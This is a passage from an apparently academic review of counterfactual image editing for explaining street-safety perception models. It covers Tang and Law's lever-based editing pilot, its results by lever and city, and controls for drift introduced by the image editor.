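f(x′) − f(x) = [f(x′) − f(x̃)] + [f(x̃) − f(x)]

Only the first part is about the tree. A later section covers the controls that separate the two.

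Augmented training makes the second part smaller, but it also changes the model. That is fine for a team building a new model to handle generated images, but it doesn't help explain why an existing safety model scored a street as it did, because the retrained model may base its scores on different features. Tang and Law left their safety model unchanged and acknowledge that they had not tuned it on edited images.

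### Can people tell what changed?

Law and colleagues then tested whether people could understand the counterfactual images better than Grad-CAM heatmaps. They ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the matching task, a participant saw two examples of the same unnamed change, such as more trees, and chose which of two further examples also showed it. A random guess would be right half the time. In the description task, a participant saw four photographs with their altered versions and described the most prominent increase in one to four words. In two parallel experiments, participants saw heatmaps instead of the altered versions and were asked which attribute the heatmaps highlighted.

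| Task | Counterfactual images | Grad-CAM heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, all attributes | 69.5% | 54.3% |
| Matching, tree | 69.0% | 49.8% |
| Matching, building | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Matching, sky | 61.8% | 57.1% |
| Description, all attributes | 60.1% | 51.3% |
| Description, tree | 82.4% | 59.8% |
| Description, building | 72.3% | 28.0% |
| Description, sky | 27.1% | 73.1% |

The matching results are based on 704 responses for the counterfactuals and 682 for the heatmaps, and the description results on 840 and 780. The reported standard errors, just under two percentage points overall, are calculated as if every response were independent. But each experiment had only 40 tasks, so if every worker did all of them, the 704 responses came from about 18 people. The true uncertainty is probably larger, although the 15-point gap in matching is unlikely to be due to chance.

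The overall description scores combine opposite results for different features. For trees and buildings together, participants were right about 78% of the time with counterfactuals and 44% with heatmaps, but for sky they were right 27.1% and 73.1% of the time. People who saw pictures with more sky wrote that there were "less buildings", "less trees" or "emptier streets", and the researchers counted these answers as wrong because they didn't mention the sky. The answers were often correct descriptions of the pictures, since buildings had gone and at least some vehicles had too. The low score therefore reflects the entangled changes and the strict marking more than a failure to see what had changed.

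The study measures whether people understand an explanation, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. An artist who painted trees into the photographs without running the tree model would probably have scored well. If the tree model had relied on some feature of the road surface, a faithful counterfactual would have shown a different road, and participants who described it accurately would have been marked wrong. The study also used an augmented regression from a different training run rather than the best one available. Its R² against SegNet's labels was 0.529 for trees and 0.564 for sky, so participants could name the attribute correctly even where the model predicted it only moderately well.

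For a safety model, the right answer in such a test isn't obvious, because nobody knows in advance which visible things affect the model's score. The purpose of explaining the model is to find them.

### Changing features instead of pictures

Researchers can avoid image-generation errors by using counterfactuals that don't require a new image. Moreno Vera, De-la-Puente and Poco (2025), in *UrbanPhysicalDisorder-4K*, study perceived safety through counterfactuals and signs of physical disorder in street views. Tang and Law describe this work as using annotated disorder features and operating in "feature space", which means that the counterfactual changes entries in a table, not the photograph.

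Suppose a model fitted to annotators' records of street conditions starts from 6 points and subtracts 1.5 for graffiti, 0.8 for litter and 0.3 for a broken window. A street with all three scores 3.4. If the target is 4.5, the researcher can reach it either by removing the graffiti, which raises the score to 4.9, or by removing the litter and repairing the window, which raises it to exactly 4.5. The first option is smaller if distance is measured by the number of changes, but the second might be smaller if it is measured by the cost of the repairs. The choice of distance is a technical matter in pixel space, but here it determines which repairs the researcher would recommend.

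The researcher can also forbid changes that a city couldn't make. *An AI-driven framework for rapid and localized optimizations of urban open spaces* (2025), which is about sky views and visibility in parks, not safety, used counterfactuals to find five strategies for improving each of ten arrangements of buildings around a park. The search kept the block's orientation, the street's width, the buildings' width and length, and the park's area fixed.

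A counterfactual in feature space can change the graffiti entry while leaving every other entry fixed. But like SHAP values for pixel shares, it explains the model fitted to the table, not a network that scores photographs. It also produces no image, so someone would have to make one before testing whether the change affects people's judgements.

### Generating a better street

At the other extreme, a generator can redesign the whole scene. In *Street Space Quality Improvement*, Zhao, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) transform street photographs to look safer, livelier or more beautiful, guided by survey data on how people perceive streets. They report an 86.36% success rate across 22 attributes.

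That figure is the share of attributes that improved, not the share of streets. An earlier poster on the project, *Subject Perception Lead Street View Image Generation* (Zhao, Ogawa and Sekimoto, 2024), gives the same percentage and calculates it from 19 improved attributes out of 22. It also reports an average improvement of 19.32%, but not whether people or a model scored the generated pictures. The group has a network that could have scored them, described in *Designing for Perception* (Zhuang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on nearly 8.8 million comparisons by 38,525 online participants, who judged photographs of Setagaya, a ward of Tokyo. If this network supplied the scores, the success rate shows how well the generator raises the network's scores, and people might still prefer the original street.

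Redesigning the whole street may be fine for a planner who wants a picture to discuss with residents, but it doesn't explain a score. If the new street has trees, fresh paving and no parked cars, any of these changes could account for the higher score. Tang and Law, on a poster about their own method, object that full-scene counterfactuals change "too much at once", which seems right for their purpose.

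A change to the whole image can affect the score even if no object changes. Zhuang and colleagues used an image-translation network to make sunny, cloudy and rainy versions of 88,000 street photographs. The sunny versions scored higher than the cloudy ones on most of the 22 attributes, and the rainy versions scored lowest. These scores appear to come from the group's perception network, not from people who viewed the generated images. The result is still useful for explaining such networks, because a generator that adds a tree and also makes the scene sunnier will probably shift the score more than the tree alone would.

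### How diffusion editors work

Zhao and colleagues built their 2024 system with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and ControlNet, an addition that makes the generated image follow the layout of another image. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by learning to remove noise.

In training, a program takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

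xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so early steps barely change the picture and late ones leave almost nothing but noise. The network receives the noisy picture xₜ, the step t and a caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise ε. For example, if a single value in the picture is 0.8, aₜ is 0.5 and the noise is 0.4, the mixture is about 0.85. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program can recover the original 0.8.

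The program draws a new picture by starting with pure noise, removing a little of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeating this many times. Many different pictures could produce the same heavily noised image, and the caption steers each estimate towards pictures that match the caption. Stable Diffusion performs these steps on a compressed code, much like Law and colleagues' z, then decodes the result into a picture.

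Several methods are designed to edit a photograph while keeping most of it unchanged. SDEdit partially obscures the photograph with noise, then removes the noise using a new caption as a guide. Adding little noise preserves the street, but removing something like graffiti takes more noise, which may also change the houses. Prompt-to-Prompt records which image regions the network linked to each word of the caption and reuses those links when someone changes a word, which helps preserve the layout. InstructPix2Pix was trained on pairs of images with instructions for turning one into the other, so users can write what they want changed.

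Inpainting gives the most control over where an edit occurs. The user masks a region, and the program fills it in while keeping the original pixels everywhere else. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) combines inpainting with guidance from a multimodal language model to study how dynamic elements of a street scene affect perception. But the mask may not cover everything an object affects in the image. If someone masks a tree and replaces it with pavement, the tree's shadow may still stretch across the road.

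Without a mask, the editor redraws the whole picture, so parts that the edit wasn't meant to change may also change. Tang and Law call these unwanted changes "non-target drift". The vanishing vehicle in the London pictures is a similar problem, but a good editor is much less likely to remove a vehicle when asked for a clean wall.

These editors made local changes practical mainly because they are already trained. Law and colleagues had to train an autoencoder, a regression and an enhancer, and each new attribute needed labels. They note that other teams had made more realistic changes to streets and façades, but only by collecting their own training images, which took substantial effort and limited the range of changes. With an instruction-following editor, a researcher can ask for graffiti to be removed from one wall, then return to the original photograph and ask for a repainted crosswalk.

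Law and colleagues' search starts from a target output and looks for a small change that moves the model towards it, so it could find a change nobody had thought of. Editing by instruction can test only changes that someone has thought to write down, because it starts with a chosen change and then measures the output. The chosen change is much easier to interpret, provided that the editor has made it and left the rest of the street alone. Tang and Law edited by instruction, using the text-guided editor Qwen-Image-Edit without masks. They had a vision-language model check each edited photograph before they compared its score with the original's.

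## Single localised edits with validity checks

Tang and Law call their editing study a pilot. The programme of XAI4CV (2026), a workshop on explaining computer-vision models, lists it as an extended abstract, a format limited to four pages. They examined which kinds of change raise the score after bad edits are removed, and how many different changes look promising on a single street.

### What a lever specifies

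A lever is one specified change to one visible part of a scene. Tang and Law write it as

l = (c, s, d, τ)

The concept c is the kind of thing to change, such as a lane marking. The scene support s is where in the photograph the change belongs, such as the edge of the road. The direction d is whether to add, remove or repair that thing. The edit template τ is a fixed form of instruction that limits what else the editor may change.

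A heatmap or a SHAP value usually gives a planner only a concept, such as "greenery". "Add modest greenery near this entrance" also gives a place, a direction and a rough amount, so someone could carry it out and someone else could check it.

The pilot used twelve levers in four families.

| Family | Idea behind it | Levers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical maintenance | Visible neglect suggests that nobody looks after the street | Graffiti removal, litter removal, facade repair, surface cleaning, shutter repair |
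| Environmental amenity | Greenery is pleasant, and people want to see and be seen | Localised greenery addition, lighting repair, tree canopy management (pruning) |
| Visual legibility | Open shopfronts let people keep an eye on the street | Signage decluttering, storefront transparency |
| Mobility infrastructure | Clear road markings make a street easier to walk | Crosswalk repainting, lane-marking repainting |

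Each lever had to have some basis in research on urban perception, differ clearly from the others, and be a change an image editor could make from a text instruction alone. The last condition ruled out structural changes and signs of social order, so this method can't detect whether a street looks unsafe because it is deserted or because it runs between blank walls.

### One lever from proposal to score

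Repainting lane markings on an Amsterdam street is one of Tang and Law's three examples of an edit that raised the score. It went through the same steps as every other lever in the pilot.

First, a vision-language model acting as planner looked at the photograph and proposed up to five levers. Tang and Law told it to choose only from the four families, tie each lever to something clearly visible, and prefer the smallest plausible change. It could not propose changes to lighting, weather or camera angle. It also had to vary the concepts rather than propose slightly stronger versions of the same repair. For faded lines, the proposed lever might have lane-marking repainting as its concept, the road edge as its support, repair as its direction, and a template for repainting the existing lines without moving them.

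The proposal then went to Qwen-Image-Edit, the text-guided editor. Its output is

x′ = G(x; c, s, d, τ, φ)

where G is the editor and φ is the random noise from which it starts drawing. A different φ gives a different picture for the same instruction, so a failed edit is worth trying again. The editor had up to five attempts at each lever. Its instructions were to preserve the viewpoint, geometry and layout, to change only the target, and to leave the sky, the road and the background alone. When repainting, it had to keep the shape and position of the lines.

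These instructions cannot guarantee that the rest of the photograph stays the same, because the editor generates a whole new picture. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the editor turns noise into the new picture, using the original photograph in two ways. A vision-language model extracts what the photograph shows, which helps the editor follow the instruction. An autoencoder compresses the photograph into a code, which the editor uses as a reference to help preserve the photograph's appearance.

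The compression replaces each 8-by-8-pixel block with 16 numbers, and the autoencoder can't recover the block exactly. On a standard set of small photographs, the reported reconstruction quality corresponds to a typical error of about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the editor, says it supports edits that require all other regions "to remain completely unchanged". Those regions can look unchanged, but their pixels won't all match the original. Tang and Law therefore describe locality as "audited, not pixel-guaranteed".

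The audit was the job of a critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which compared the edited photograph with the original on four criteria:

- **Same place.** The picture still shows the same Amsterdam street.
- **Locality.** The main change is at or near the road edge.
- **Realism.** The new paint looks physically possible and fits the scene.
- **Plausibility.** The change is recognisably lane-marking repainting, in the right place and not overdone.

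The fourth criterion's name is a little misleading, since it is mostly about whether the editor did what the lever specified. The critic also had to check whether anything at the target had visibly changed. Tang and Law told it to ignore slight drift in tone or texture unless this altered the meaning of the scene. Few edits would pass without that allowance, but it means a valid edit can differ from the original in places other than the road edge.

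If an attempt failed, the editor tried again. The first attempt to pass all four checks became the valid edit, and the safety model scored it only after that. This order is a strength of the design. If the researchers had scored all five attempts and kept the best, they would have been selecting images that happened to score highly.

The last step is to compute the score shift, Δ = f(x′) − f(x). If the Amsterdam street scored 6.2 before repainting and 6.7 after, Δ would be +0.5. Any lever with a shift above 0.1 went on a shortlist for a future study with people. The next lever for that street, perhaps litter removal, would start from the original photograph rather than the repainted one.

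For f, Tang and Law cite *Global Streetscapes* (2024), which used vision transformers already trained on Place Pulse 2.0 and gives the safety model's accuracy as 76.7%. The code that strawmelon11 published as *human-perception-place-pulse* has the same accuracy figures and shows how the score arises. It resizes the photograph to 384 by 384 pixels, and the network produces one number for each of two classes. If z is the "safe" number minus the other, the score is

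f = 10 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score is a probability multiplied by ten, so the shortlist threshold of 0.1 is one percentage point. The curve also flattens towards both ends, so the same change in the network's evidence, z, moves the score less on streets that already score near 0 or 10. Raising z by 0.5 takes a street from 5.0 to 6.2, but from 9.0 only to 9.4.

The accuracy looks low for a model trained on the two extremes of Place Pulse. If the test images also came from those extremes, the model misclassified nearly a quarter of them. Some of the errors may be in the labels, because most Place Pulse images received few votes.

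### What the pilot found

Tang and Law selected 50 photographs from SPECS, the five-country survey, with ten each from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. The scenes varied in starting score and visual complexity. The planner proposed five levers for each scene, and 177 of the 250 led to a valid edit. Every scene had at least one valid edit, and 40 of the 50 had three or four.

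The valid edits raised the score by 0.366 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.199 to 0.537. The median was 0.184, so some large increases pulled the average up. Individual shifts ranged from −3.62 to +3.84.

| Lever | Valid edits | Mean score shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti removal | 4 | +0.396 | +0.121 to +0.670 |
| Litter removal | 25 | +0.296 | −0.128 to +0.743 |
| Facade repair | 4 | +0.519 | +0.105 to +0.949 |
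| Surface cleaning | 38 | +0.352 | +0.026 to +0.684 |
| *All physical maintenance* | 71 | +0.344 | +0.107 to +0.584 |
| Localised greenery addition | 32 | +0.650 | +0.241 to +1.070 |
| Lighting repair | 8 | −0.232 | −0.598 to +0.173 |
| Tree canopy management | 14 | −0.245 | −0.952 to +0.446 |
| *All environmental amenity* | 54 | +0.287 | −0.041 to +0.610 |
| Signage decluttering | 5 | −0.631 | −1.294 to −0.151 |
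| Storefront transparency | 2 | +0.958 | +0.184 to +1.732 |
| *All visual legibility* | 7 | −0.177 | −0.927 to +0.599 |
| Crosswalk repainting | 15 | +0.767 | +0.255 to +1.261 |
| Lane-marking repainting | 30 | +0.485 | +0.045 to +0.934 |
| *All mobility infrastructure* | 45 | +0.579 | +0.244 to +0.923 |
| **All valid edits** | 177 | +0.366 | +0.199 to +0.537 |

Shutter repair produced no valid edits, so it has no row.

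The averages appear to cover all 177 valid edits, although the original caption suggests that they cover only edits that reached the 0.1 threshold. Three levers have negative averages, which would be impossible if only those edits were included, and weighting each lever's average by its number of valid edits gives +0.366, the figure for all 177. The caption is probably just badly worded, but taken literally, it implies that Tang and Law discarded every edit that lowered the score.

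Some of the rows are based on very few edits. Tang and Law computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the observed shifts and seeing how much the average varies. There were only two storefront edits, so the ends of that interval are the two shifts themselves, +0.184 and +1.732. The interval for graffiti removal is above zero, but it comes from four walls, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow in samples that small. Greenery, crosswalks and surface cleaning have better support. Litter removal has no clear effect, even with 25 edits.

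Crosswalk repainting scored higher on average than surface cleaning, but the averages come from different sets of streets, because the planner could propose repainting only where it detected a crosswalk and litter removal only where it detected litter. The difference therefore doesn't show that a city should prioritise repainting over cleaning. Ranking the two for a particular street requires comparing the score shifts on that street.

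In the pilot, 95 of the 177 valid edits passed the 0.1 threshold, or 1.9 per scene. This count is weak evidence that the edits tend to raise the score, because the threshold is very low compared with how much the shifts vary. The interval for the overall average implies a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. If the shifts were normally distributed around zero with that standard deviation, about 82 of them would still exceed 0.1. The overall average is better evidence, since it lies about four standard errors above zero.

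Among the edit families, physical maintenance had the most shortlisted edits, with 38, then mobility infrastructure with 28, environmental amenity with 27 and visual legibility with 2. When Tang and Law raised the threshold to a full point, environmental amenity and mobility infrastructure kept the most edits. Cleaning and repairs seem to raise the score often but slightly, while greenery and road markings sometimes raise it a lot.

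### Differences between scenes and cities

Ten scenes had no edit above the threshold, 16 had one and 24 had several. If every valid edit had the same chance of exceeding the threshold in every scene, about 4 scenes would have none and about 32 would have several. The shifts therefore seem to depend partly on the photograph, not only on the lever.

The streets themselves may explain this, since a street that already scores 9.5 has little room to rise, and some streets may be in a state where almost any repair helps. But the editor redraws the whole photograph for every lever, so redrawing certain photographs may itself raise the model's score, whatever the instruction was. In any of these cases, a researcher learns less from five edits of one street than from single edits of five streets. If the bootstrap treated the 177 edits as separate cases, as Tang and Law's description suggests, the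 intervals are too narrow.

The city averages need the same caution, since each one rests on ten photographs.

| City | Valid edits out of 50 | Mean score shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 38 | +0.742 | +0.398 to +1.089 |
| San Francisco | 36 | +0.704 | +0.285 to +1.105 |
| Amsterdam | 40 | +0.400 | +0.073 to +0.764 |
| Singapore | 31 | −0.012 | −0.383 to +0.352 |
| Abuja | 32 | −0.136 | −0.441 to +0.141 |

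Santiago and San Francisco had 2.6 and 2.5 shortlisted edits per scene, while Abuja had 1.1. The planner may have proposed a different mix of levers in Abuja, and the scenes may have started from different scores. The model may also respond less to repairs on kinds of street it rarely saw in training. The lower count therefore doesn't show that Abuja's streets are harder to improve.

Quintana and colleagues compared a model of this type with people's ratings of unedited SPECS photographs, city by city. In Santiago, the model's median safety score was 3% above the human median, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for Santiago, the city with the largest average shift. But a model can match the general level of a city's scores and still respond to a repainted line in a way that no resident would.

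Tang and Law also asked whether low-scoring streets offer more levers. They found almost no relationship between a scene's starting score and its number of valid edits (a rank correlation of 0.10, p = 0.511), and suggest that the geometry of the scene matters more. But the planner proposed five edits for every scene, so the number of valid edits only measures how often the editor succeeded, not how much room a street has for improvement. An edit also counts as valid even if it lowers the score.

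### Why 73 proposals failed

For the other 73 proposals, the editor used up its attempts without passing the checks. All 73 failed on plausibility, but this is less informative than the other failures, because an edit that does nothing or changes the wrong thing can't be recognisable as the requested lever. In 45 cases the target showed no visible change, in 25 the changes spread beyond the target, and in 5 the result looked unrealistic. No edit turned the street into a different place. These counts add up to 75, so at least one edit failed in more than one of these ways.

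The largest group is edits that changed too little. This may be partly because the instructions limit each edit to the smallest plausible change and rule out nearly everything else. Looser instructions would probably make the edits more visible but also cause more of the unwanted changes seen in the 25 cases of drift.

Tang and Law show three of the rejected pictures. In Santiago, the editor added a new zebra crossing in the foreground instead of repairing the worn markings at the junction. In Abuja, it put shrubs on the wrong verge. In Amsterdam, it made shop windows opaque and black instead of more transparent. Tang and Law's poster states that "A score-changing edit is not automatically evidence." A safety model would have scored each of these pictures, and anyone looking only at the score would have attributed it to an intended change that the editor hadn't made.

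Lighting repair had the lowest success rate of any lever, at 30%. Its eight valid edits imply about 27 proposals and 19 failures, a quarter of all rejections. One likely reason is that the pilot's SPECS photographs were all taken in daylight, when a mended lamp looks much like a broken one. This also makes the average of −0.232 weak evidence about lighting, because people value street lamps after dark.

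Because rejected edits are excluded, a lever's average covers only the changes that the editor could draw, which may be the easy ones. Tang and Law state that the share of valid edits describes the editor and not the street. As editors improve, a lever's average could change simply because harder cases begin to pass.

### What an edit adds to an attribution

Suppose a SHAP analysis attributes +0.3 of a street's score to trees. A planner can't tell from this which tree matters, whether another would help, or where to put it. If an image edit adds a planter beside a particular entrance and the score rises by 0.6, the planner can see how much that specific change raises the model's score for that street.

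A localised edit can fail in two ways. The editor may be unable to make the change, which leaves no result to report, whereas Grad-CAM will produce a heatmap for almost any photograph. Tang and Law regard the requirement that a proposed change make sense and be possible to generate before it counts as their main contribution to explanation in general. In the second, more interesting kind of failure, the editor makes the change and the critic accepts it, but the score moves in the opposite direction to the one urban design theory predicts.

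Pruning lowered the average safety score by 0.245, while adding greenery raised it by 0.650. The planner proposed pruning for overgrown trees, and designers would expect it to make a place feel safer, because a thinner canopy should open up the view along the street and make pedestrians easier to see. Tang and Law suspect that the model has learned a simple rule of "more green = safer", whether or not the greenery blocks anyone's view.

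The methods in the earlier sections would have had trouble revealing such a rule. A heatmap can highlight the trees but can't show how trimming them would change the score. A linear share model with a positive coefficient for trees has the rule built in, since removing any leaves must lower its prediction. Testing whether the image network behaves the same way requires removing some leaves from the picture and scoring it again.

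Still, the pruning result is weak. It comes from 14 edits, and its interval runs from −0.952 to +0.446, so pruning might have no effect on the score or even a positive one. The gap of about 0.9 points between greenery and pruning is better supported, at roughly two standard errors. But a gap would also appear if adding plants raised the score and pruning had no effect, which isn't the rule Tang and Law have in mind.

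The two levers were also applied to different streets. Pruning requires overgrown trees, so the pruned streets were already green and may have started with high scores. A street that scores 9.0 can fall much further than it can rise. If redrawing the photographs changed their scores at random, the average change for high-scoring streets could be negative even if the model had learned no rule about greenery.

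Better tests would be easy to run because none of them needs human participants. A researcher could pick streets that have both an overgrown tree and a bare stretch of pavement, and try both levers on each. A more direct test would add greenery that should make a street feel less safe, such as a tall hedge along a narrow footpath. If the score rose there too, the evidence that the model follows a crude rule that more greenery means more safety would be much stronger. The high scores that Dubey and colleagues' network gave to forest highways already hint at such a rule.

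Signage decluttering also went against the theory. It was supposed to make a street easier to read, but it lowered the score by 0.631. This is the only lever whose whole interval lies below zero, although it rests on five edits. Tang and Law suggest that the model associates many commercial signs with busy streets. If so, the model isn't necessarily wrong. People may well feel safer where there are shops, and researchers could ask them whether they do.

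### How far Tang and Law take the results

Tang and Law's claims are more cautious than those in many of the attribution studies. They have no human ratings of the edited pictures, so they use the score shift to rank possible interventions for later testing and warn against reading it as a measured effect on people. Repainting crosswalks and lane lines produced the largest average shift of any family of edits, but Tang and Law leave open whether this has anything to do with safety from crime.

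They also don't claim causal identification. The critic makes it more likely that the lane markings alone changed the score, but it can't rule out other changes that affect the model's output.

When Tang and Law say that a scene has several levers, they mean that several separate edits each passed the checks. They also don't claim that the effects add up. If repainting the lines and clearing the litter each raise a street's score by 0.5, doing both might raise it by 1.0, but the pilot never tested combined edits. One reason to expect a smaller increase is that the score flattens out near the top of the scale. Another is that the effects of two edits may overlap, as those of litter removal and surface cleaning probably do on a dirty pavement.

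Their argument about simple changes, such as adding greenery or removing graffiti, goes further than the evidence. They say the direction of the shift is "grounded in large-scale crowdsourced pairwise preference" and is therefore useful for choosing what to test on people. The votes do come from people, but the voters compared different streets, never the same street with and without its graffiti. The model could therefore have learned to score greener streets as safer even if people cared only about upkeep, like the imaginary network 4 + 2g from the SHAP section. Their argument is a good reason to test greenery early, but not to expect the test to succeed.

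Their poster proposes treating the valid edit with the largest score shift as the strongest lever. With four noisy shifts per street, the largest will often be the one that noise inflated most, so it will tend to overstate the edit's effect. Repeating the winning edit with new random noise, and estimating its effect only from the new shifts, would remove most of that bias.

Tang and Law next plan a study in which people see pairs of pictures in random order and choose the one that looks safer. They would also like to train the critic to agree with human raters, improve the editor with masks or feedback, and train the planner on the pilot's results so that it proposes levers that are likely to work. Training the planner before the human study carries a risk, because a planner rewarded for raising this model's score would learn to propose planting and avoid pruning. People would then get few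 chances to say whether they prefer the clearer view.

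## What can make an edit's score shift misleading

In an invented example, a street scores 5.00 and an image editor adds a planter beside an entrance. The new photograph passes every check and scores 5.65. The researcher then gives the editor the original photograph again, this time with an instruction to leave it unchanged, and the result scores 5.40. The editor can therefore raise the score by 0.40 without adding any greenery, which leaves

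0.65 − 0.40 = +0.25

to credit to the planter.

This no-change re-render is the simplest control for an edited image. Tang and Law's pilot reports neither this control nor an irrelevant edit, such as repainting a parked car, that would disturb the photograph about as much as the real edit. If no-change re-renders of the pilot's scenes raised the score by 0.37 on average, re-rendering alone would account for the pilot's whole average shift. It would not explain the differences between levers as easily, because an offset common to all edits cancels out when comparing two levers.

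Even the +0.25 is uncertain, because the editor starts from random noise and each re-render gets a different score. If five re-renders shifted the score by 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and five versions of the planter edit averaged +0.65 with the same spread, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15, so a gap of 0.25 could plausibly be due to chance.

The subtraction also assumes that the editor alters the rest of the picture equally whether it is told to add a planter or to change nothing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, use no-change instructions to study editors, but they warn that an edit is not simply the intended change plus a separate, fixed drift. The estimate therefore needs to be checked with other controls.

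### What editors change without being asked

Wang and colleagues told four editors ten times in a row to leave an image unchanged. For photographs of architecture, the normalised pixel difference from the original (0 means identical) reached 0.15 for FLUX.2 and 0.22 for Qwen Image 2.0, which comes from the team that made the pilot's editor. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, also found that a version of FLUX.2 lost fine texture and developed a strong colour shift over a sequence that included such instructions. A single pass should do much less damage than ten. Wang and colleagues also ran the parts of two editors separately and traced the drift in tone and overall structure mainly to the network that draws the new picture, so a better autoencoder alone wouldn't prevent it.

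Even a single edit can change more than the instruction asked for. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 editors on 572 images. After one edit, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 84.2 out of 100 for preserving content that the instruction didn't target, the third-lowest result, while the best editor scored 95.3. Qwen-Image-Edit also raised a learned measure of visual appeal from about 4.4 to 5.9. The instructions probably don't explain the increase, since Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the measure by only 0.05 when given the same ones.

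An editor that makes photographs prettier is a particular problem for safety models. Dubey and colleagues' network gave similar scores for safety and beauty, so a similar network would probably give a prettier street a higher safety score whatever the editor was told to change. This can't fully explain the pilot's results, because some levers lowered the score, but it could have inflated all the averages.

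Small requests cause drift too. *RAGE* (2026) shows two existing methods altering other parts of a cat when the instruction was to change its eye colour. Difference maps in *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) show Qwen-Image-Edit changing a woman's appearance when the instruction had nothing to do with her. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example similar to signage decluttering, in which removing a sign shifts the lighting of the whole scene. They trained an editor to avoid such side effects, but pixel change outside the target fell by only 8.4%.

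### Separating the planter from the drift

A mask can remove most of the drift. After the edit, the researcher copies the original pixels back everywhere except in a region around the planter. If m is 1 inside that region and 0 outside it, the new picture is

m · x′ + (1 − m) · x

If the score shift then falls from +0.65 to almost zero, the planter didn't cause it. The researcher can also put the original doorway into the edited surroundings to measure how much the drift alone changes the score.

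Even with a mask, drift inside the masked region remains, the planter's shadow may fall outside it, and the join may be visible. The simulated editor in *ConserveEdit* (2026) shifts the whole frame by a pixel or two in a fifth of its edits. A real editor that did this would leave a visible join unless the researcher realigned the pictures first. *DragFlow* (2025) instead holds the background fixed during editing, which may give a cleaner join.

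An irrelevant edit tests whether any visible alteration would have raised the score. If repainting a bin of about the planter's size gives +0.60, only 0.05 of the planter's gain can be attributed to greenery. Any edit chosen as irrelevant might still affect perceived safety, so several would be better than one. They should also resemble the edit under test. *MIRAGE* (2026) combined its method with a recent version of Qwen-Image-Edit and found that some edited regions came out slightly blurred, most noticeably after removals. A fair control for graffiti removal would therefore also remove something, perhaps the lettering on a parked van.

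The researcher can also ask the editor to take the planter out again. If the score stays at 5.65 with the planter gone, the planter didn't raise it. However, this photograph has been through the editor twice, so it should be compared with one that has been through twice with no-change instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, five edits and their reversals left Qwen Image 2.0's architecture photographs 0.22 from the originals, the same as ten no-change instructions did.

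Another test is to vary the amount of greenery. If the drift is always 0.40 and each planter adds 0.25, then one, two and three planters should shift the score by 0.65, 0.90 and 1.15. If all three shifted it by about 0.65, that would be evidence against an effect of greenery, though not decisive, because a real effect can level off. A rising pattern isn't decisive either, since larger edits may cause more drift. The pilot has no such data because its planner avoided stronger and weaker versions of the same lever.

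### Measures from counterfactual image generation

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) turned several of these ideas into standard measures. They tested generators on handwritten digits, faces and brain scans, using diagrams that show which attributes affect others. Tang and Law cite this benchmark, and their checks roughly match three of its four measures.

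| Measure | What it tests | Closest check in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | How far an image moves from the original after one and ten passes with no attribute changed | None |
| Effectiveness | Whether a predictor trained on real images finds the intended attribute in the new one | Plausibility |
| Realism | How closely the features of generated images match those of real ones | Realism |
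| Minimality | Whether the image has changed enough to leave its old class while staying closer to the original than other real images of the new class do | Same place and locality |

Composition, the no-change control, tests how well a generator preserves an image that it re-renders without an edit. Melistas and colleagues measure it in pixels and with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a network extracts from two images. For faces in their simpler test, the best generator had an LPIPS distance of 0.063 after one pass and 0.200 after ten. The model that preserved faces worst at ten passes had distances of 0.290 and 0.462, respectively. A safety researcher should also measure the change in the safety score, f(x̃) − f(x), where x is the original photograph and x̃ is the re-rendered one, because a tiny change in pixels can shift the score a lot.

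A generator can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the harder face test, the generator with the most realistic pictures failed to preserve people's identities and backgrounds. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returned the original image would score perfectly on composition. It would also score perfectly on reversibility, the undo test, which Melistas and colleagues left out because some interventions can't be undone.

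Measured effectiveness depends on the predictor. Melistas and colleagues' baldness classifier did poorly whichever attribute they changed, probably because few people in the training data were bald. A classifier for broken shutters could do poorly for the same reason. As the causal diagrams show, a clean edit may also need to change more than its target. A real tree casts shade, so adding a tree without its shade makes the picture less accurate.

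The benchmark's rankings are of little use for judging current editors, because its best generator failed on images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Its measures are still usable, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applied versions of all four to a text-to-image diffusion model.

### What the critic can miss

The pilot's critic had instructions to excuse minor unintended changes in tone and texture, which image editors easily introduce. Vision-language models also make mistakes without such instructions. In *EdiVal-Agent*, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL, now an old model, agreed with people 75.2% of the time on whether an edit followed its instruction. Adding an object detector raised agreement to 81.3%, while people agreed with each other 85.5% of the time.

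Newer tests give mixed results. In *VETO* (2026), a Gemini model agreed with the majority of five raters on 87.0% of edited images, but a Qwen model agreed on only 71.9%. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026) reports about 80% agreement for Gemini 3 Flash, which often rejected edits over subtle changes that people accepted. Critics can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. None of these figures is for GPT-5.4, which the pilot used as its critic, and none is specific to street scenes.

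Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, altered edited images in ways that left the quality of the requested edit intact, then compared the change in five MLLM judges' ratings with each judge's own noise. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture moved the ratings more than any change to the whole image did. The effect of changing colour saturation never clearly exceeded the noise. A judge of edit quality should ignore saturation, but a critic that also ignores it would pass colour shifts that could change a safety score.

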